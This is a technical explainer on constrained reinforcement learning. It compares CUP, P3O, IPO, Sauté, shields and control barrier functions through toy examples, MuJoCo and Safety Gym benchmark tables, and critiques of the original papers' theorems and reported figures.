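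CUP is partly protected against endless oscillation. After the seventh update, $p$ dips to about 0.25, then rises again and settles at 0.30. The ordinary Lagrangian agent jumped between extremes, but in CUP a slightly larger $\nu$ moves the projected policy only slightly further, because the KL term penalizes the change. At $\nu = 0.067$, the reward step raises $p$ from 0.30 to 0.44 and the projection lowers it back to 0.30.

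In theory, CUP corrects an update before the agent acts on it, but the published algorithm mostly corrects it afterwards. The algorithm is best understood as a Lagrangian method that separates the reward step from the cost step and applies the multiplier to the cost step. It needs only first-order gradients, as Yang and colleagues claimed, so each update takes less computation than in CPO or PCPO.

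### Results on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues compared CUP with five other methods on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the speed-limit tasks, the cost at each step is the robot's speed, so the agent has to travel without going too fast. In Humanoid-Circle, a human-shaped robot earns reward for running around a circle and incurs a cost whenever it leaves a strip that is narrower than the circle. All policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The results are averages over ten random seeds and the last 500 rounds of training. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

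| Task (cost limit) | CUP | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1743.66 / 99.11 | 1662.53 / 101.31 | 1012.02 / 112.45 | 1030.17 / 120.76 |
| Hopper (83) | 2025.56 / 79.98 | 1687.72 / 102.3 | 1010.2 / 83.28 | 875.89 / 76.6 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 33.38 / 23.31 | 28.15 / 26.54 | 35.58 / 54.91 | 18.77 / 42.07 |
| Humanoid (20) | 1066.83 / 19.91 | 542.5 / 20.04 | 322.11 / 22.94 | 326.95 / 26.13 |
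| Humanoid-Circle (50) | 768.65 / 48.23 | 713.04 / 47.73 | 243.35 / 41.17 | 237.54 / 43.64 |

CUP was the only method with an average cost under the limit in all five tasks, and in each task it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit. Its largest lead over FOCOPS was in Humanoid, where its return was nearly twice as high at about the same cost. In Hopper, its return was 20% higher than that of FOCOPS, whose cost was well over the limit. In Swimmer, PPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than CUP, but its cost was more than twice the limit. PCPO, which isn't in the table, had a return of 37.73 in Swimmer at three times the cost limit. FOCOPS came closest to CUP overall. Its average cost in Humanoid was only 0.04 over the limit, and in Humanoid-Circle the gap between its return and CUP's was smaller than the spread of 63.70 in CUP's results.

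CUP's average costs are mostly just below the limit, as expected from a constraint on average cost. These averages don't show how many episodes exceeded the limit. Costs late in an episode also count for little, because the published algorithm discounts costs by a factor of 0.99 per step before comparing them with the limit. A cost 300 steps into a 1,000-step episode has about 5% of its original weight.

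Some of the settings make the comparison harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues capped PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier at 1 and CUP's at 2. The caps aren't directly comparable because the multipliers have different units, but a cap that is too low can keep an agent over the limit throughout training. The settings listed for CUP also omit a clipping range. They include a "temperature" of 1.5 and a trust-region bound of 0.02, the same values as for FOCOPS, but neither setting appears in CUP's published algorithm. It is therefore unclear which version of the first step produced these numbers.

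CUP did less well in Safety Gym. The cost limit was 25 in all four tasks, in which a point robot or a car had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

| Task (cost limit 25) | CUP: return / cost | Best other method within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 23.74 / 24.74 | PPO-Lagrangian, 16.17 / 21.82 |
| Point Button | 19.52 / 26.67 | FOCOPS, 8.36 / 18.56 |
| Car Goal | 27.41 / 30.81 | TRPO-Lagrangian, 17.78 / 23.00 |
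| Car Button | 12.12 / 29.41 | FOCOPS, 9.47 / 19.60 |

CUP met the cost limit only in Point Goal. In the other three tasks it exceeded the limit, but its return was higher than that of any method that stayed within it. In Car Goal, CPO had an even higher return, 33.00, and exceeded the limit by about as much as CUP. In Point Button, CUP exceeded the limit by less than 2 and had more than double the return of FOCOPS, a tradeoff many designers would accept. Its cost was 23% over the limit in Car Goal and 18% over in Car Button, and its higher return in those tasks could simply be a result of exceeding the limit.

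The paper's account of these results is also inconsistent. The caption for the learning curves lists three seeds, but the caption for the results table lists ten. In the discussion, CUP's return in Point Button is 21.27 "within the safety region", but in the table it is 19.52, with a cost above the limit. The discussion also has CPO's cost of 30.50 in Car Goal as higher than CUP's, which is 30.81 in the table. Until someone reconciles these figures, the MuJoCo results are the better evidence for CUP.

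### How much the settings matter

Yang and colleagues also varied CUP's $\alpha$ and clipping range $\epsilon$ separately, and report that performance stayed stable and the cost kept fluctuating around its limit. A cost that does this is over the limit part of the time, so the result is evidence of robustness to tuning more than of safety. In Swimmer, they tried cost limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and report that CUP learned safe policies at each one.

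During CUP training, the multiplier $\nu$ stayed inactive while the estimated cost was below the limit, most clearly in Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, and rose when the cost went over. The CUP paper suggests reading the multiplier's size as a measure of how hard a task is to make safe. This is the behaviour the update rule would produce, and it confirms that the multiplier determines when the projection has any effect.

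Yang and colleagues did not vary $\beta$, the coefficient on which the safety theorem depends, in any of their tests. They also did not compare CUP with a version that applies the same clipping and multiplier in a single combined step. PPO-Lagrangian uses a combined step, so it would nearly be that version if its settings matched CUP's. Without such a test, CUP's advantage on MuJoCo could come from the separate projection or from how the researchers tuned each method.

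## How does P3O turn the cost limit into a penalty in the loss?

P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, handles reward and cost in a single step, without a projection or a multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to PPO's loss. The term is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit, and above the limit it rises in proportion to the excess. (Other reinforcement-learning algorithms share the name P3O.)

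### One loss with two clipped terms

P3O minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \kappa\,\max\{0,\ \mathcal{L}_C\},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\max\big(\rho_t \hat A_{C,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_{C,t}\big)\Big] + (1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big).$$

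$\mathcal{L}_R$ is PPO's clipped objective with the sign reversed, because training minimizes the loss. $\mathcal{L}_C$ estimates how far the new policy's cost will be over the limit. It adds the change predicted from the cost advantages to an offset, which is the old policy's excess over the limit. The factor $1-\gamma$ converts that offset from a discounted total to an average per step, so that both terms have the same units. The penalty factor $\kappa$ sets how much the new policy's estimated excess counts against reward.

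Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 25, and the old policy's measured cost is 35. The offset is $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$, so the penalty is positive when the update begins. It pushes the policy away from costly actions until the clipped average cost advantage falls to −0.1, after which the loss depends only on the reward. If the measured cost were 20, the offset would be −0.05, and the penalty would stay at zero unless the update raised the clipped average cost advantage above 0.05.

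In these figures, 35 and 25 are discounted totals. If they are instead undiscounted totals over a 1,000-step episode, the excess is 0.01 per step, and an offset of 0.1 requires ten times the necessary reduction.

The cost term takes a maximum where the reward term takes a minimum. Once an update has cut a costly action's probability to 0.8 times its old value, cutting it more doesn't reduce the cost term further. Any increase in the probability counts in full, so clipping never understates an increase in cost.

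The ten-step task has no discounting, so 1/10 replaces $1-\gamma$. At the starting point $p = 0.25$, the cost is 2.5 and the offset is −0.05, so the penalty begins at $p = 0.30$. PPO's reward term alone would raise $p$ to 0.40. With $\kappa = 1$ and exact measurements, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.30$, so P3O stops there. CUP's published algorithm went to 0.40 from the same starting point because its multiplier was still zero.

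P3O moves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.40, then 0.32, then 0.30, and clipping limits the first two moves. CPO also needed three updates from the same starting point, two of them recovery steps. P3O minimises the same loss whether or not the current policy is within the limit, which Zhang and colleagues count among its main advantages.

### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Unlike the fixed price that failed in the ten-step task, P3O's factor applies only to cost above the limit. Ignoring the clipping, the agent maximises

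$$4 + 6p - \kappa\,\max(0,\ 10p - 3).$$

Up to $p = 0.3$, the penalty is zero and the score rises with $p$. Above 0.3, the score changes by $6 - 10\kappa$ per unit of $p$. For any $\kappa$ above 0.6, the score then falls, so the best choice is exactly $p = 0.3$. If $\kappa$ is below 0.6, the score keeps rising, so the agent takes only risky actions.

This makes it an exact penalty, meaning that a finite weight is enough to give the same solution as the constrained problem. Exactness depends on the sharp corner at the limit. A squared penalty, $\kappa(10p-3)^2$, would be almost flat just above the limit, so the agent would always exceed the limit slightly. Its average cost would be $3 + 0.3/\kappa$, which is 3.3 for $\kappa = 1$ and 3.03 for $\kappa = 10$, and reaches 3 only for an infinite $\kappa$.

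In Theorem 1, Zhang and colleagues claim that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. (With several constraints, $\kappa$ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier.) In the ten-step task the multiplier is 0.6. At $\kappa = 0.6$, however, every $p$ from 0.3 to 1 scores 5.8, so an agent that always takes the risky action also solves the penalised problem. The theorem should therefore require $\kappa$ to be strictly greater than the multiplier. The attempted proof by contradiction shows only that a solution that breaks the limit scores no better than the constrained optimum, so the two can still tie.

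### Where the proof needs convexity

This slip is easy to repair, but the proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit minimises the Lagrangian over all policies, which is harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues infer this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test for a constrained optimum, but those conditions only require the Lagrangian to be flat at that policy. In a convex problem, a flat point is always the minimum. The loss is not convex in a neural network's weights, so a flat point may be a local minimum, a saddle point or a maximum.

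A change to the ten-step task shows what can go wrong. Suppose the ten steps form five pairs. Every step gives a reward of 0.4, and a pair gives 1.2 more if both of its actions are risky. Each risky action still has a cost of 1. For an agent that can't tell the steps apart, the return is $4 + 6p^2$ and the cost is $10p$. The best policy within the limit is still $p = 0.3$, with a return of 4.54 and a multiplier of 0.36.

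The value $\kappa = 0.4$ therefore satisfies the theorem's condition. But an agent that always takes the risky action has a penalised score of $10 - 0.4 \times 7 = 7.2$, which is far better than 4.54. The choice $p = 0.3$ becomes the best again only when $\kappa$ is above 0.78.

The outcome of training would depend on the agent's starting $p$. With $\kappa = 0.4$, an agent that started at a low $p$ would stop at 0.3, because just above the limit the penalty rises faster than the return. An agent that started at 0.5 would climb to $p = 1$ and stay there, where its cost would be 10, well above the limit of 3.

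Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove exactness under conditions that do support it. The problem must be convex, some policy must be strictly within the limit, and $\kappa$ must be strictly greater than the multiplier. (A theorem in their main text still has "at least".)

A CMDP with finitely many states and actions can meet the convexity condition. Return and cost are both linear in how often the agent takes each action in each state, so the problem is a linear program in those frequencies. In the task with pairs, an agent that remembers its last action can make both actions in a pair risky or neither. Its best return then rises linearly with its cost, and any $\kappa$ above 0.6 works.

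This property may not hold when the network can represent only some policies. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) studies problems with this kind of hidden convexity. Its main method uses a squared penalty, but the paper finds that an exact penalty suits the analysis better when the problem isn't smooth.

The theorem still explains why a large finite $\kappa$ can work without distorting the solution, but it doesn't guarantee that a $\kappa$ just above the multiplier is enough for a neural network.

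### Two demands on the penalty factor

Like the other methods' surrogates, P3O's loss averages over the states that the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the resulting error by

$$(1 + \kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies. $\varepsilon$ is the largest average advantage, in reward or cost, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The authors shorten this to $\mathcal{O}(\kappa m \sqrt{\delta})$.

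With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$, $\kappa = 20$ and one constraint, the bound is 294 times $\varepsilon$. Like CPO's bound, it is too loose to be a practical guarantee, but it does show that the error can grow with $\kappa$ and with the number of constraints. Smaller updates reduce the bound only slowly, since halving it requires cutting the KL divergence to a quarter.

Theorem 1 therefore calls for a $\kappa$ larger than a multiplier that is unknown in advance, while Theorem 2 calls for a small $\kappa$. To handle this, the published algorithm multiplies $\kappa$ by a constant greater than 1 after each gradient step, up to a maximum. It ends the update when the KL divergence leaves the trust region.

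Zhang and colleagues also offer a simpler option, keeping $\kappa$ fixed and normalising the advantages, so that each batch has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. In the ten-step task, this changes the critical value of $\kappa$ from 0.6 to 1 and makes it independent of the units of reward, much as Stooke and colleagues' rescaling did for the multiplier. Zhang and colleagues list $\kappa = 20$ for all their tasks and report stable results over a wide range of values.

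Normalising the cost advantages can slow the policy's approach to the cost limit if the offset stays in its original units. At $p = 0.5$, the cost advantages in the ten-step task have a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalising doubles them. The penalty then switches off at $p = 0.4$ instead of 0.3, and the update removes only half of the excess. The next update uses a new cost measurement and removes some of what is left, so the policy still approaches the limit.

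Noise in the measured cost affects P3O more directly than it affects a multiplier. In the main experiments, a batch holds about 30 full-length episodes. For 30 episodes of the ten-step task at $p = 0.3$, the measured average cost has a standard deviation of about 0.26, so it will be above 3 in roughly half of the batches even though the true cost is exactly 3. When the measured cost is above 3, the penalty is active from the start of the update, and when it is below 3, the penalty begins too late. An ordinary multiplier with a small step size averages these errors over many batches. P3O reacts to each batch separately, which avoids the multiplier's lag but doesn't average out the errors. Belouadah and colleagues add that a large penalty factor amplifies errors in the gradient.

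### IPO's barrier

Zhang and colleagues describe interior-point policy optimisation (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2020, as the method most similar to P3O. IPO also adds a fixed term to PPO's objective, but the term is a logarithmic barrier,

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big),$$

where the designer chooses $t > 0$. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the agent has a reason to keep away from the limit before it breaks it.

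In the ten-step task, the best policy under this objective has an average cost of $3 - 1.67/t$. For $t = 1$, the cost is 1.33 and the return is 4.8, and for $t = 10$, they are 2.83 and 5.7. However large $t$ is, the average cost stays below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues call this the bias of barrier methods. A larger $t$ reduces the bias but makes the barrier steeper near the limit, which can cause numerical problems.

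The barrier is also undefined for a policy over the limit, because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. IPO therefore needs a starting policy within the limit, or a separate procedure to find one. An untrained robot may run into too many hazards to start within the limit. P3O's penalty is defined for every policy, including those over the limit.

IPO's barrier did not reliably keep the cost below the limit in tests by Belouadah and colleagues. They ran IPO on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25, and its final average cost exceeded the limit in eight of them, ranging from 25.6 to 34.7. Perhaps noisy estimates and large updates carry the policy past the barrier, where the formula can no longer bring it back.

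### Tests on two tasks

Zhang and colleagues compared P3O with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, using five random seeds per method. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving around a circle of radius 10. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step beyond a boundary that cuts off part of the circle. In PointGather, a simple point robot earns 1 for every apple it collects, and each bomb it touches subtracts 1 from the reward and adds 1 to the cost. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

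| Method | AntCircle: reward | AntCircle: cost (limit 50) | PointGather: reward | PointGather: cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87 | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

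P3O earned the most reward in both tasks. In AntCircle it also came closest to using its full cost allowance. FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian left between a third and a half of theirs unused, which may explain part of the difference in reward. P3O's lead of about 22 over FOCOPS is no larger than the uncertainty in that difference.

PointGather is better evidence for P3O. On that task, P3O had the same average cost as FOCOPS and almost 50% more reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned about a quarter less reward than P3O, at a slightly lower cost.

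The paper says that P3O satisfies the "hard" constraint, but its average cost in PointGather was 0.51, slightly over the limit of 0.5. The cost counts the bombs the robot touches, so every episode in which it touches one exceeds the limit. With an average of 0.51, as many as 51% of episodes could have exceeded it.

The paper's text gives lower percentage gains for P3O than its table implies. Zhang and colleagues report that P3O improves on CPO by 15%, PPO-Lagrangian by 24% and FOCOPS by 9% in AntCircle, and by 34%, 23% and 31% in PointGather. Dividing each difference by the other method's reward, as is usual, gives 18%, 34% and 9% for AntCircle, and 47%, 31% and 46% for PointGather. The published figures roughly match the table only if one divides by P3O's reward instead.

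Zhang and colleagues added P3O and FOCOPS to Ray and colleagues' code and ran all the methods in it. They attribute the weaker results of PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS partly to the starting value and learning rate of their multipliers, which suggests that other settings might have narrowed the gap. They also trained P3O on AntCircle with several cost limits, and report that its cost settled close to each limit. In Safety Gym's Point Goal task, CPO achieved a high return but exceeded the cost limit.

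### Several limits and several agents

To handle a second constraint, P3O only needs a second penalty term in the loss. CPO and FOCOPS use formulas designed for a single constraint, and these become awkward with several. Zhang and colleagues tested P3O with two constraints in a navigation task, where one cost was for entering hazard zones (limit 25) and the other for hitting pillars (limit 20).

When the loss included only one cost, the agent met that cost's limit but broke the other. When it included both, the trained agent met both limits but earned less reward, as expected under stricter limits. Early in training, the agent broke the hazard limit but rarely hit a pillar, because the pillars were hard to reach by moving at random. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet. P3O therefore had to reduce the hazard cost to its limit while keeping the pillar cost from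 rising above its own.

This was a single task with two constraints. The error bound grows with the number of constraints, and all the penalties share the same $\kappa$, so the result doesn't show how P3O would perform with ten constraints.

The multi-agent test used three agents that had to reach three destinations without colliding. Each collision between two agents added 1 to the cost, which was limited to 0.5 per episode. The agents had separate observations but shared the reward and the cost. Zhang and colleagues replaced the loss in multi-agent PPO with P3O's, and report that the agents improved their reward while meeting the collision limit. The agents did better on both reward and collisions when the value networks could use all three agents' observations during training. The baseline was multi-agent PPO without a constraint, so the test shows that the penalty works in this setting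 but doesn't show whether it works better than a multiplier.

### Later penalty methods

Researchers have since changed the shape of P3O's penalty and the point where it begins. Belouadah and colleagues describe exterior penalty policy optimisation (EPO, 2024), which mixes a linear penalty with a squared one and trains a separate network to set the balance. Their own method, CSPO, also uses a squared penalty, which it adds to the multiplier as a correction. On its own, the squared penalty would leave some excess cost, as it does in the ten-step task, but the multiplier can remove that excess, so CSPO doesn't need a very large penalty factor.

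P3O lets a single update use all the remaining allowance without penalty, but C3PO, a variant by Milosevic and colleagues, penalises any update that uses more than a fraction $w$ of it. With $w = 1$, the two methods are identical. Milosevic and colleagues used $w = 0.05$, so an agent in the ten-step task with an average cost of 2 could raise it only to 2.05 in the next update, and then to about 2.10. At that rate, the unused allowance halves about every 14 updates. If the policy is over the limit, C3PO uses P3O's penalty unchanged.

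The reason for this caution is that an agent that reaches the limit early may get stuck at a poor policy there. C3PO is meant to approach the limit gradually, along what is known in optimisation theory as the central path, and to end up without the bias of a fixed barrier. Milosevic and colleagues tested it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. In a box-pushing task, it had a return of 4.5 at a cost of 20.2, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods had returns of 1.0 or less. But its final cost was well over the limit in Point Goal (37.9) and Car Button (53.4). In the Humanoid task, its cost was only 1.2, and its return was lower than CPO's.

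Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame the sharp corner in P3O's penalty for unstable training near the limit. Their method, IP3O, replaces the corner with a smooth curve that also rewards the agent for staying below the limit. This reward levels off as the cost falls further, so the agent doesn't give up on the task just to keep lowering its cost. They argue that earlier penalty methods, including IPO, act only after a violation, which is true of P3O but not of IPO's barrier.

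With the smooth curve, the penalty is no longer exact. With the penalty factor of 20 that Hazra and colleagues used, and a value of 0.5 for the parameter $\alpha$ that controls the curve, the best policy in the ten-step task has an average cost of about 1.25 instead of 3. The same gap of 1.75 would matter much less with a limit of 25. Hazra and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that their penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The proof requires the reward for safety to be smaller than the Lagrangian's, but just below the limit it is not smaller whenever the penalty factor exceeds the multiplier. Their error bound includes an extra term for the loss of exactness.

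In experiments by Hazra and colleagues, IP3O had the fewest violations overall in two of three groups of tasks. In the third group, the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, it often exceeded the limit but earned much more reward on some tasks. They attribute this to using a lower $\alpha$ of 0.1 for that group, compared with 0.5 and 1.0 for the other two. Anyone using IP3O therefore has to tune $\alpha$ as well as the penalty factor.

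## What does each method assume about the environment?

Sauté, CUP and P3O need neither a model of how actions change the state nor a feasible initial policy (one that already meets the cost limit). They differ in what they require of the cost signal and the episodes. The table compares them with the Lagrangian method and CPO.

| | Sauté | CUP | P3O | Lagrangian method | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
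| Must costs be non-negative? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| When must the agent get a cost at every step? | In training and in use | In training | In training | In training | In training |
| What does the limit apply to? | Every episode | The average | The average | The average | The average |
| Why does it need episodes that end? | To refill the budget | To measure cost | To measure cost | To measure cost | To measure cost |
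| Does it need a feasible first policy? | No | No, but the safety proof assumes one | No | No | No, it makes recovery steps |
| How does it handle several limits? | One extra input each, untested | Derived for one | One penalty each, tested with two | One multiplier each | Simple formula for one only |
| Can it reuse old data? | Yes, with SAC | No | No | Yes, with SAC | No |

Sauté requires costs of zero or more because it relies on a running total that never falls. Suppose the ten-step task had a third action that repairs earlier harm, with a cost of −1. An agent that took four risky actions and then made one repair would finish with a total of 3, which is within the limit. This episode would be acceptable under CUP and P3O, which constrain only the total, but Sauté would penalise the agent after the fourth risky action. The right treatment depends on the harm. Paying for a broken vase may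 be enough to make up for it, but a car whose battery runs flat halfway can't reach a charger at its destination.

A Sauté policy takes the remaining budget as input along with ordinary observations, so cost must be measured for as long as the policy runs. If a robot's own sensors can't detect collisions, for example, its recorded budget will stay full even after it hits something. Policies trained with CUP or P3O take only ordinary observations, so they need costs only during training, when a simulator or a human reviewer can supply them.

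Sauté can reuse old data. The designer knows how the remaining safety budget changes, so a recorded step that used 1 unit when 3 remained also shows what would have happened with 2 remaining. Sootla and colleagues suggest using this known update to offset the extra samples that a larger state requires, but did not test this.

### Sauté's conditions A1 to A3

The Bellman equation holds for Sauté's environment under three conditions (Theorem 2). Sootla and colleagues state these conditions for a task cost that the agent minimises, which one can read as the highest possible reward minus the actual one.

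A1 requires the reshaped task cost to be bounded, measurable (a technical requirement that practical tasks meet), non-negative and lower semi-continuous. Lower semi-continuity means that where the cost jumps, its value at the jump must be the lower one. Sauté's reshaped cost jumps to $n$ when the balance falls below zero. A balance of exactly zero still counts as safe, so the ordinary task cost applies there, and this is the lower value if $n$ is at least as large.

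OmniSafe's version of Sauté breaks this condition because it counts a balance of exactly zero as a violation. Suppose an agent can spend any amount of budget at each step and earns more by spending more. It has to leave some budget unspent to avoid a violation, but it could always earn more by leaving less, so no best policy exists.

A2 requires the set of actions to be compact. For actions described by numbers, this means the set is bounded and includes its endpoints, as with motor torques from −1 to 1. Together with the other conditions, this ensures that a best action exists.

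Under A3, the transitions must be weakly continuous, meaning that a small change in the state, the balance or the action changes the probabilities of what comes next only slightly. Sootla and colleagues give the example of a next state that follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance change continuously.

Sauté RL calls the conditions mild, and the ten-step task meets all three because it has finitely many states and actions. But A3 covers the balance as well as the robot's physical state. In Sauté's formulation, cost depends on the current state and action, so a jump in cost makes the next balance jump too. Safety Gym's default cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone. A robot just inside the edge loses a unit of budget that a robot just outside keeps, so A3 fails, strictly speaking. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case, though Sauté may still work there because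 the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

### When no policy is safe with probability one

Sauté's safety guarantee also requires that some policy can meet the limit with probability one. Theorem 3 assumes that the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost. Every policy has a finite expected cost when the penalty is finite, because the reshaped cost is bounded, but an infinite penalty makes the expected cost infinite for any policy with some chance of exceeding the limit. Even a little randomness in the environment can give every policy such a chance, which would make the assumption false.

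Suppose the safe action in the ten-step task has a 1% chance of a cost of 1, while the risky action still always has a cost of 1. An agent that always plays safe will break the limit, with a total cost of 4 or more, about twice in a million episodes. No policy can do better, so none can guarantee staying within the limit. With an infinite penalty, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so an agent that breaks the limit in every episode scores the same as one that breaks it twice in a million.

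Only the approximation with a finite $n$ remains, and it can still distinguish good policies from bad ones. An agent that takes its three risky actions first exceeds the limit in 6.8% of episodes, because any of the seven safe actions that follow may add an unexpected cost. If the agent also has a clock, it can take safe actions first and risky ones only when its balance covers all the remaining steps. It then earns 5.76 on average, almost the full 5.8, and exceeds the limit only twice in a million episodes.

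A finite penalty encourages this kind of caution. But if perfect safety is impossible, the designer has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable. Sauté has no setting for that probability, so the designer can only adjust it indirectly, through the penalty $n$.

### Why CUP and P3O need small updates and accurate costs

CUP and P3O predict costs from old data. Their predictions are exact in the ten-step task but can be wrong when an accident requires two choices. In one such task, the agent enters a room with probability 10% and, once inside, presses a button with probability 10%. Pressing the button incurs a cost of 100, so the average cost is 1 per episode.

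Suppose an update raises both probabilities to 20%. The surrogate adds 1 to the cost for entering more often and 1 for pressing more often, so the predicted cost is 3, exactly at the limit. The true cost is $100 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4$. The surrogate is too low because it assumes the agent will still enter the room only 10% of the time.

If the update had raised the probabilities to only 11%, the prediction would have been 1.2 and the true cost 1.21. A step one-tenth the size makes the error one-hundredth as large. This is why both methods need small updates, and why the error bounds in Yang et al. and Zhang et al. grow with the KL divergence between the two policies.

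Small updates don't help if the measured cost is wrong, and rare costs are hard to measure. A limit of 3 allows the agent in this example to have an accident in 3% of its episodes. At that rate, a batch of 30 episodes, about the size Zhang and colleagues used, has a 40% chance of containing no accident. The measured cost is then 0, and the batch contains no evidence that the button is dangerous. A single accident brings the measured cost to 3.33, which is over the limit.

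CUP's multiplier averages out some of this noise, unlike P3O's penalty, but CUP still estimates its cost advantages from a single batch. Measuring the average cost with a standard error of 0.3 would take about 3,200 episodes, compared with 23 for the ten-step task at $p = 0.3$.

Delaying costs leaves their total unchanged but makes it harder to tell which action caused them. If the ten-step task reported all its costs at the end, a risky first action at $p = 0.3$ would still have a cost advantage of 0.7. But an estimate of that advantage from one episode would have a standard deviation of 1.37, because it would include the costs of the other nine actions.

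In longer tasks, GAE also reduces the weight of distant costs. With CUP's settings, a cost that arrives 100 steps after the action that caused it contributes only about 0.2% of its size directly to that action's advantage estimate. The rest has to come through the cost value network, which must learn to predict the cost from the states in between.

Delayed costs affect Sauté even more. If the cost arrives only at the end of the ten-step task, the balance stays at 3 throughout, and an agent without a memory or a clock can't tell how much cost it has incurred. The best return it can earn while always staying within the limit falls from 5.8 back to 4.

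### Shields and safety layers

None of these methods can guarantee that the agent is safe in its first episodes. Sauer's master's thesis, *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), sorted about 30 algorithms by whether they can train without a single violation. Very few can, and those few need some knowledge of the environment in advance.

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks the unsafe ones. According to Sauer, the original shield, by Alshiekh and colleagues, requires a simplified model of the environment that covers everything relevant to safety, and a rule in formal logic that defines safe behaviour. Given both, it prevents all violations from the first step of training and interferes with the agent as little as possible.

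For the ten-step task, a shield could be a counter that blocks the risky action after its third use. Even an untrained agent would stay within the limit in every episode. An untrained Sauté agent gets the same count as an input but hasn't yet learned to act on it. However, the designer of the shield must know in advance how much each action counts toward the limit, whereas the Sauté agent learns this by trying the actions.

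If the safe action sometimes has a cost of 1, no shield can prevent every violation. Könighofer and colleagues designed shields for random environments, which can only limit the probability of a violation. Other methods, such as SPICE, learn a model during training instead of requiring one in advance. Sauer points out that these methods can't certify safety at all times, since the learned model may be wrong. MPS also requires accurate knowledge of the environment, because it simulates an action and allows it only if a backup policy could still bring the agent to safety afterwards.

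A safety layer changes an unsafe action instead of blocking it. OptLayer, for example, adds a constrained optimisation step after the policy network, so the action that reaches the robot always satisfies the constraints. It can keep the agent safe throughout training but needs precise knowledge of the task. SEditor uses a second policy that learns to correct the first one's actions. It doesn't need a model, but the second policy makes mistakes while it is learning, so SEditor can't guarantee zero violations.

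### Guarantees from control theory

Control barrier functions keep a system inside a safe region. The designer defines a function $\phi(x)$ that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and the controller picks actions that stop $\phi$ from falling below zero. To do this, it needs to know something about how the system moves:

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u.$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state, $f$ is how the system moves by itself, $u$ is the action, and $g$ describes the action's effect. Most methods of this type assume that the dynamics are known or have only a few uncertain parameters.

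*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (Ray, Nakahira and Kar, 2024) proves that a controller that observes only the present state can't guarantee zero violations if $f$ is unknown, even if $g$ is known exactly. For example, if a boat is at the edge of a channel and the pilot doesn't know the current, steering away from the edge may not be enough to keep the boat inside.

Under certain assumptions, a very short history is enough to overcome this. Suppose the boat is drifting towards the edge at 0.5 metres per second and the pilot wants it to move away at 0.1, so its velocity has to change by 0.6. If each unit of thrust changes the velocity by between 0.5 and 1.5 metres per second, adding slightly more than 1.2 units will be enough in the worst case. The pilot doesn't need to know the current because the measured drift already includes it.

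The algorithm of Ray, Nakahira and Kar works in the same way. Away from the edge, it leaves the agent's action unchanged. When $\phi$ falls to a chosen margin, it corrects the last action so that $\phi$ starts to rise at a chosen rate or faster. It needs to know which directions the controls act in, and bounds on their strength. The controls must also be able to push the state in every direction. This excludes many ordinary machines, such as a robot whose state includes position and velocity but whose motors act directly only on velocity.

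The guarantee of zero violations assumes continuous time. A real controller acts at intervals, and its motors may be too weak to make the correction. The designer therefore has to choose a margin and a recovery rate that the hardware can achieve.

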